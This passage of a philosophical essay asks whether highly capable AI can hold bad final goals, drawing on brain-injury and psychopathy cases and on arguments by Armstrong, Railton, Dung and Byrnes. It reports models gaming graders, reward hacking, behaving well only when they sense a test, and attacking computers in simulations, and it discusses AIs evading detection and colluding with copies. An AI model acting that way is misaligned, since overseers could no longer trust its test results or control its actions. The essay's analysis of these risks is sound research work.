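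High capability also makes good scores on alignment tests harder to trust. In one test, a late version of a model in training had to produce a random odd number. A stray piece of text suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. If the text had suggested that the grader rewarded honesty or kindness, the model might have supplied those instead. Qi, Wright and colleagues' model attacked other people's computers in every simulation they based on a recent real incident, yet they found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong with it. A correlation between capability and good behaviour on such tests could therefore mean that more capable models have better aims, or that they are better at working out what the tests reward.

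## How far the human cases bear on artificial agents

People have pursued their own goals for decades, which no AI system has yet done. They are therefore useful evidence about capable agents, if what is true of human minds is also true of machines. Armstrong gives the simplest argument that it is.

1. Some human being has had goal G.
2. If we can build a human-level AI at all, we can build one with any goal that a human being has had.
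3. So we could build a human-level AI with goal G.

The first premise is easy to grant for many unpleasant goals. Armstrong's examples include serial killers and the crowds who used to enjoy public torture. The second premise is safest for a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of one person's brain, because a working copy will want what the person wanted. His reasons are less direct for other designs. Designers will probably imitate the human mind because it is their only model of general intelligence, and human goals are the ones we understand best.

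Armstrong says little about how well the people on his list could act on their motives, but the clinical cases offer some evidence. He defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average person. A perfect emulation of EVR would fail that standard despite its superior IQ, because it couldn't get through a day of sorting documents. An emulation of the man who robbed a petrol station to save himself a walk would plan no better than he did. Emulations of the patients who kept several neurologists supplying them with levodopa would be more likely to meet the standard, as would an emulation of anyone who is callous but lives an orderly life.

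Armstrong also thinks engineers could go beyond the goals people have had, though he calls this more speculative. They might start with a mind like that of a charity worker devoted to saving lives he never sees, and replace "saving lives" with "making paperclips". Parkinson's patients give this idea modest support, since a change of prescription can give someone a powerful new desire. But the new desires are for things such as gambling, sex and food, which already appeal to most people, and doctors haven't reported a drug that makes anyone want paperclips.

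Another of Armstrong's methods leaves the original goals unchanged. Many people, including some who organised the transport for genocides, work hard for ends they don't share because they need the salary. The man in Armstrong's example does so because he has a gun to his head. Armstrong suggests building this kind of coercion into a single program, where a simple routine measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the program when progress is poor. The program as a whole then pursues G, and the routine doesn't have to be clever.

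### Why superhuman machines need a further argument

None of this evidence covers machines much more intelligent than people. Armstrong says that intelligence "isn't varying much" at the human level, so the only question there is how widely goals can vary. A superintelligence would have to come from some process, such as a machine repeatedly improving itself, and that process might exclude goals that are possible in principle. The thesis could then fail in two ways. The first, which Armstrong calls incompleteness, is that no superintelligence we could build would be able to have goals from certain large categories. The second, convergence, is that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a few goals, a smaller range than people have now.

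Anyone who expects a clever machine to become good is relying on convergence, which Armstrong considers very unlikely. Designers who want a machine to have goal G will try to stop its goal from drifting, so convergence would have to occur despite their efforts, even if they saw it coming. He also asks why a failed attempt to build in G should lead to one of a few particular goals rather than any of a wide range of accidental ones. He concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

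One of his arguments does build on the human-level case. Suppose someone makes an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if we took various actions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask it about each available action and choose whichever served G best. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must hold that oracles are impossible.

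The pair would be less powerful than it sounds, because the human-level partner can ask only about plans it has thought of, unless the oracle also suggests some. People who believe that machines must learn abilities and values together will doubt that anyone could build an oracle without values.

### The case for entanglement

The philosopher Peter Railton defends that belief most fully in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He begins with how babies learn. The people around a baby matter more to her than anything else, so she has to learn to predict them. To predict them well, she has to represent what they want and believe from their point of view as well as her own. By their second year, toddlers can tell from a failed attempt what an adult was trying to do, and they will help a stranger finish the job without prompting or reward.

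Learning also takes trust. A baby who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they worked would never get the proof, because she would need her eyes to see it. Similarly, she has to start by relying on other people and become choosier with experience. Railton thinks this readiness to cooperate is as basic to human learning as perception or memory. A two-year-old is said to be about as good at solving problems alone as a chimpanzee of the same age. But the child will also join in a task with others and share what they gain, and Railton traces language and the accumulation of knowledge to that difference.

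On this account, people use the same general abilities to learn about the world and to judge right and wrong. Brain-imaging studies fit this idea, because moral judgment relies heavily on a network that also serves memory, imagining possible futures and working out what others are thinking. Railton also polled his students informally. In one scenario, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by beckoning to a man, who will step onto the track and die. Between 60 and 70% said you shouldn't. In another, you can wave five people off the track, but a sixth person will follow the same signal into the trolley's path, and 70 to 90% said you should wave. Most also said they would trust a roommate less for having beckoned, but few said this about waving. Railton thinks the students answered this way because they were picturing the kind of person who would do such a thing, which is an ordinary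 social skill.

Railton concludes that if responsiveness to ethics and general intelligence share a root, engineers could not remove that responsiveness from a highly intelligent machine without "serious impairment" to its general intelligence (the entanglement hypothesis). He doesn't think the machine would need feelings, and he expects much of the argument to hold for any learners that gain from cooperating. His clinical evidence is that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing harm to themselves. That evidence is weak, because callousness is only slightly linked to low intelligence, and the evidence of serious planning failures comes from people whom clinicians selected partly because their lives were chaotic.

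Railton also concedes that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and can do well for years by taking advantage of everyone else. He replies that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building one, and that no known society consists mainly of such people. This is a good point about societies, but a single exploiter is enough to show that high competence can coexist with badly specified goals. A machine that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can likewise exploit knowledge that it did not help to produce.

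### Intelligence that comes with values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reaches a similar position from biology. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Reactions like these rule out harmful actions before natural selection eliminates the animal, and they direct its attention to what matters for its survival. Without some such mechanism, the animal would face what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is that any situation has too many possible consequences to consider. A chess player with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, and ordinary life is much less restricted than chess.

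A machine that tried to score every possible plan by the number of paperclips it would produce would never make any. The paper argues that to be intelligent in the real world, an agent needs many values to determine what is relevant, and that a mind with so many values would not sacrifice everything to one of them.

The first half of this is convincing, since an agent does have to ignore most possibilities. But any goal can determine which ones it ignores. A strong chess program copes with those 10<sup>88</sup> sequences by learning which positions tend to lead to a win. A paperclip machine could learn equally well which situations tend to lead to more paperclips.

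The paper also says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and uses this to explain pecking orders and wars. So the values that evolved along with intelligence aren't especially moral. Even if every intelligent agent must have a rich set of values, those values could be bad.

### Understanding, motivation and reward

Dung replies to Railton that an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it, and he gives much the same reply to people who expect a clever machine to reconsider its goals. A superintelligence that wrote the best papers in ethics might still want only paperclips. If so, it doesn't matter whether moral reasoning is entangled with other reasoning, because neither kind supplies a new final goal. Dung adds that Railton's conclusion, read strictly, is compatible with the orthogonality thesis but bears on the default claim, because it implies that a superintelligence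 would probably have moral abilities.

This deals with only half of Railton's case. Much of his evidence is about knowing what matters to other people, which a swindler also has to know. But Railton defines sensitivity to ethics as a capacity both to detect what is ethically relevant and to respond to it appropriately. A baby's readiness to trust and help is also a motive rather than knowledge. If nothing could become intelligent without that motive, then certain abilities would depend on having certain goals, which is what Dung says a critic must show.

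However, the motive to cooperate may not have to last. Railton himself expects trust to become more selective with experience. A learner that cooperated while it was weak and stopped when it no longer needed help would keep what it had learned.

Dung also gives a positive argument based on reinforcement learning. Designers can train a system to do well by almost any reward function, the rule that sets its score. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely, which scores well but is pointless as a way of playing. If the reward function gives the system its final goal, and its intelligence is its skill at raising the score, then its goal and its intelligence are independent.

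He acknowledges that this argument has limits. A system learns nothing if rewards are too rare. Nobody knows whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the broad real-world ability of a superintelligence, and if only a few could, that level of ability would limit the goals a system could have. The argument may also fail for systems that learn in other ways, such as by predicting text, because it is harder to say what their final goals would be.

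The first step has a further weakness. The agent in CoinRun got its reward for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right, so reward functions evidently don't determine goals as neatly as Dung assumes. This does little to help his opponents, though, because it means a system can become skilful while acquiring an aim that nobody chose.

### Byrnes on drives and learning

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. Byrnes thinks it begins life producing more or less random output and learns everything from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely ready-made, and it contains the innate drives and sends out the rewards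 that train the rest of the brain. Squirrels and people may learn in much the same way but find different things rewarding, such as burying nuts for squirrels and having other people's respect for humans.

Someone building a brain-like AI could copy the brain's learning part and write a new steering part. Byrnes sorts the drives that the steering part might contain into three groups. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for a mind to become intelligent at all. Others, such as disgust or the fear of spiders, are human but optional. The rest would be new, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Whether the orthogonality thesis holds for such a machine depends largely on whether sympathy is necessary or optional.

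Byrnes thinks general intelligence does not require typical social drives. His main examples are people he calls high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them well, and reports that they understood science, language and themselves, and could carry out elaborate plans. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient called SM, who has no amygdala and feels few negative social emotions. He counts all of these people as generally intelligent, although their social drives differ greatly.

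A couple of acquaintances are not much evidence, and most diagnosed psychopaths plan far worse than the people Byrnes describes. He also accepts that sociopaths have some social drives, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. His cases suggest that a mind can manage with very little sympathy, but not that it can manage without any interest in people, so Railton could say that a drive to engage with others belongs in the necessary group. Byrnes partly agrees, since he suspects that a brain-like AI would need an innate tendency to attend to human speech and activity, at least early in its training. But a machine can pay close attention to people without wishing them well.

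Ventromedial damage is damage to the cortex, which belongs to the learning part in Byrnes's division, so we should expect it to reduce competence. Byrnes thinks that people who differ in their social drives have the same basic circuits set to different strengths. This suggests that a machine with a strange reward function and an undamaged learning system would be more like a psychopath than like EVR.

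Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that we should expect artificial superintelligence to be callous unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. He knows of two methods that work for finding the right actions in very difficult tasks. One is to imitate people. The other is to search for actions that will bring about a desired result, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. In his view, programs that search this way use any means available, so if their programmers train them not to lie, they learn to avoid getting caught instead.

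The existence of psychopaths supports this prediction much less than it supports the possibility claim. On Byrnes's own account, most people have the same kind of learning system as psychopaths but aren't ruthless. He attributes this to the social drives that evolution gave us, and says that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function with the same effect. His prediction therefore depends on how hard it is to write one, which we can't learn from the psychology of callous people.

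Ordinary kind people show that at least one such reward function exists. In his replies to readers of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes calls this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive, because becoming a kind adult may also require growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed. One reader objected that pretending to care about one's friends would fail in the long run, because people are good at reading each other and it is hard to keep a false story consistent alongside the true one. Byrnes answered that most of us find such pretence draining because of our emotions, and that a sociopath wouldn't find it draining.

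### Language models

Byrnes doesn't apply this argument to today's language models. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, and that they aren't ruthless because most of the people they imitate aren't. His later *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* also mostly excludes these models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and adds that they have no wish to dominate anyone because they lack the drives that make animals compete.

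If this is right, brain injuries and personality disorders are a poor guide to the inner workings of a language model, which has no hypothalamus and has never had a lesion. But a model can also imitate the villains in human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* puts the chance that a language model would propose feeding people into a paperclip factory at zero. That seems too low, given that models that learned to give bad advice about car maintenance went on to recommend robbing a bank.

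Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, and Byrnes expects one of two outcomes. Language models may keep depending on imitation, in which case he thinks they will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI will. Or developers will find a way to take them far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require the kind of search that makes a system ruthless.

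He asks readers to imagine millions of models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and told to invent new sciences, as our ancestors did. Something has to determine which new ideas the models keep. If that is a fixed objective, what they learned from us will make up less and less of what they know, and he expects the decency they copied from us to fade as well.

Several readers disputed this. One thought it more likely than not that developers could keep such models decent by continuing to train their character as the models learned. Another suggestion was that a learner with good values would set itself tasks that fit those values and notice when the results began to diverge from them.

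Neither side can yet point to a decisive case. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model in environments where it could cheat, and it later attacked other organisations' computers in simulations, much as Byrnes would predict. But the model had first been trained to imitate human text, and it seemed to behave well when it detected no sign of a grader. We can learn more about language models from experiments like this one, which vary the training and observe how the aims change, than from any patient.

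### How patients differ from machines

Patients like EVR are weak evidence about machines because a lesion damages a mind that has already developed, whereas training builds a machine's abilities and aims together. Psychopathy is a closer match because it starts early, but even a callous child grows up curious and among people. The difference from lesion patients also makes machines look more dangerous, since a machine that had the wrong aims from the beginning would lack the decent habits a patient may keep from before the injury.

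Patients also share a set of evolved drives. Even the most callous person gets hungry and tired and dislikes pain, so human goals cover only a small part of the range Bostrom describes. If people with such similar drives can still have terrible aims, such aims should be easier to produce in machines, whose designers can reward anything they can measure. Goals can therefore probably vary more widely than they do in the human cases.

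The human cases may overstate how capable a badly motivated agent can be on its own. EVR had parents to live with, and a swindler depends on a public that mostly tells the truth. Without the people around them, both would look much less competent. But AIs might be able to support each other in this way. In his replies to readers of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes mentions that ruthless AIs could cooperate with copies of themselves, provided that they all wanted the same outcome rather than each wanting its own advantage. A million paperclip machines could trust each other completely, as Railton thinks learners must, without trusting humans at all.

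Human intelligence also varies very little compared with the distance to a superintelligence. In the pooled studies, callousness had a correlation of −.16 with intelligence. If that relationship continued in a straight line, an assumption justified only by its simplicity, agents ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would on average be 1.6 standard deviations less callous than the average person. About one in twenty would still be more callous than the average person. But the line could just as easily flatten or steepen beyond the measured range. People who expect very high intelligence to bring goodness and people who expect the opposite can both fairly say that nobody has tested it at that level.

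Finally, a designed agent need not inherit the human connection between emotion and planning. If Damasio is right, EVR couldn't choose because his feelings no longer marked some options as better than others. A program can instead rank options by giving each a numerical score. In that case, EVR's bankruptcy is no reason to expect an unfeeling machine to be incompetent, which removes one of the better objections to the possibility claim.

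The same freedom makes it risky to infer from people how machines will behave by default, because a machine could easily lack whatever link there is between human reasoning and sympathy. Designers could also add safeguards that people don't have. Railton recommends machines that stay somewhat uncertain about the goals we give them, so that they can suspend a goal when there is evidence that it is doing harm.

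### A worked update with invented numbers

The same human cases should change our confidence in the possibility claim and the default claim by different amounts. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman considers three hypotheses about highly capable machines, and gives them these probabilities:

- They cannot have bad final goals (30%).
- They can, but given how people build them, they usually won't (40%).
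- They can, and usually will (30%).

The possibility claim is true under the second and third hypotheses, so she gives it a probability of 70%. A pessimistic version of the default claim, that such machines will usually have bad goals, is true only under the third, so she gives it 30%.

She then becomes convinced that some highly competent people have bad final goals. If machines cannot be both capable and bad, she thinks, whatever prevents it would probably affect people too, so she would have had only a 10% chance of finding such people. On either of the other hypotheses she puts the chance at 50%. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each starting probability by the chance of the evidence:

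0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03  
0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20  
0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

The total is 0.38. Her new probability for the possibility claim is 0.35 / 0.38, or 92%, and for the default claim it is 0.15 / 0.38, or 39%.

This assumes that people are a reliable guide to machines. Suppose she thinks there is only an even chance that they are any guide at all. If they aren't, her chance of finding such people would have been 50% on every hypothesis. The figure for the first hypothesis then rises to 30%, the average of 10% and 50%, and the evidence is weaker.

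She also learns that more intelligent people behave slightly better on average. She thinks this finding is 60% likely if capable machines are always or mostly good and 50% likely if they are usually bad.

| Stage | Possibility claim | Default claim |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 30% |
| After the human cases, taken at face value | 92% | 39% |
| After the human cases, with an even chance that they are no guide to machines | 80% | 34% |
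| After the average behaviour of intelligent people as well | 78% | 30% |

She ends up noticeably more confident in the possibility claim and exactly as confident in the default claim as when she started. The human cases at first raised her confidence in the default claim, but only because they made the first hypothesis less likely, which left more probability for the other two. They didn't change the odds between "usually won't" and "usually will", which stayed at four to three until she considered averages.

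The result depends heavily on how much she trusts the comparison between people and machines. If she thought there was a 10% chance that people were any guide to machines, the human cases would raise her confidence in the possibility claim from 70% to 72%. If she put that chance at 90%, they would raise her confidence to 89%.

How much the human cases should change her mind also depends on what she already believed. If Armstrong's theoretical arguments had already made her 98% sure of the possibility claim, the human cases would raise that to 99.6%, even taken at face value. If she also started with odds of four to three between the second and third hypotheses, her confidence in the default claim would rise from 42% by less than one percentage point. She would learn much more about the default claim from experiments on how training shapes a machine's goals.
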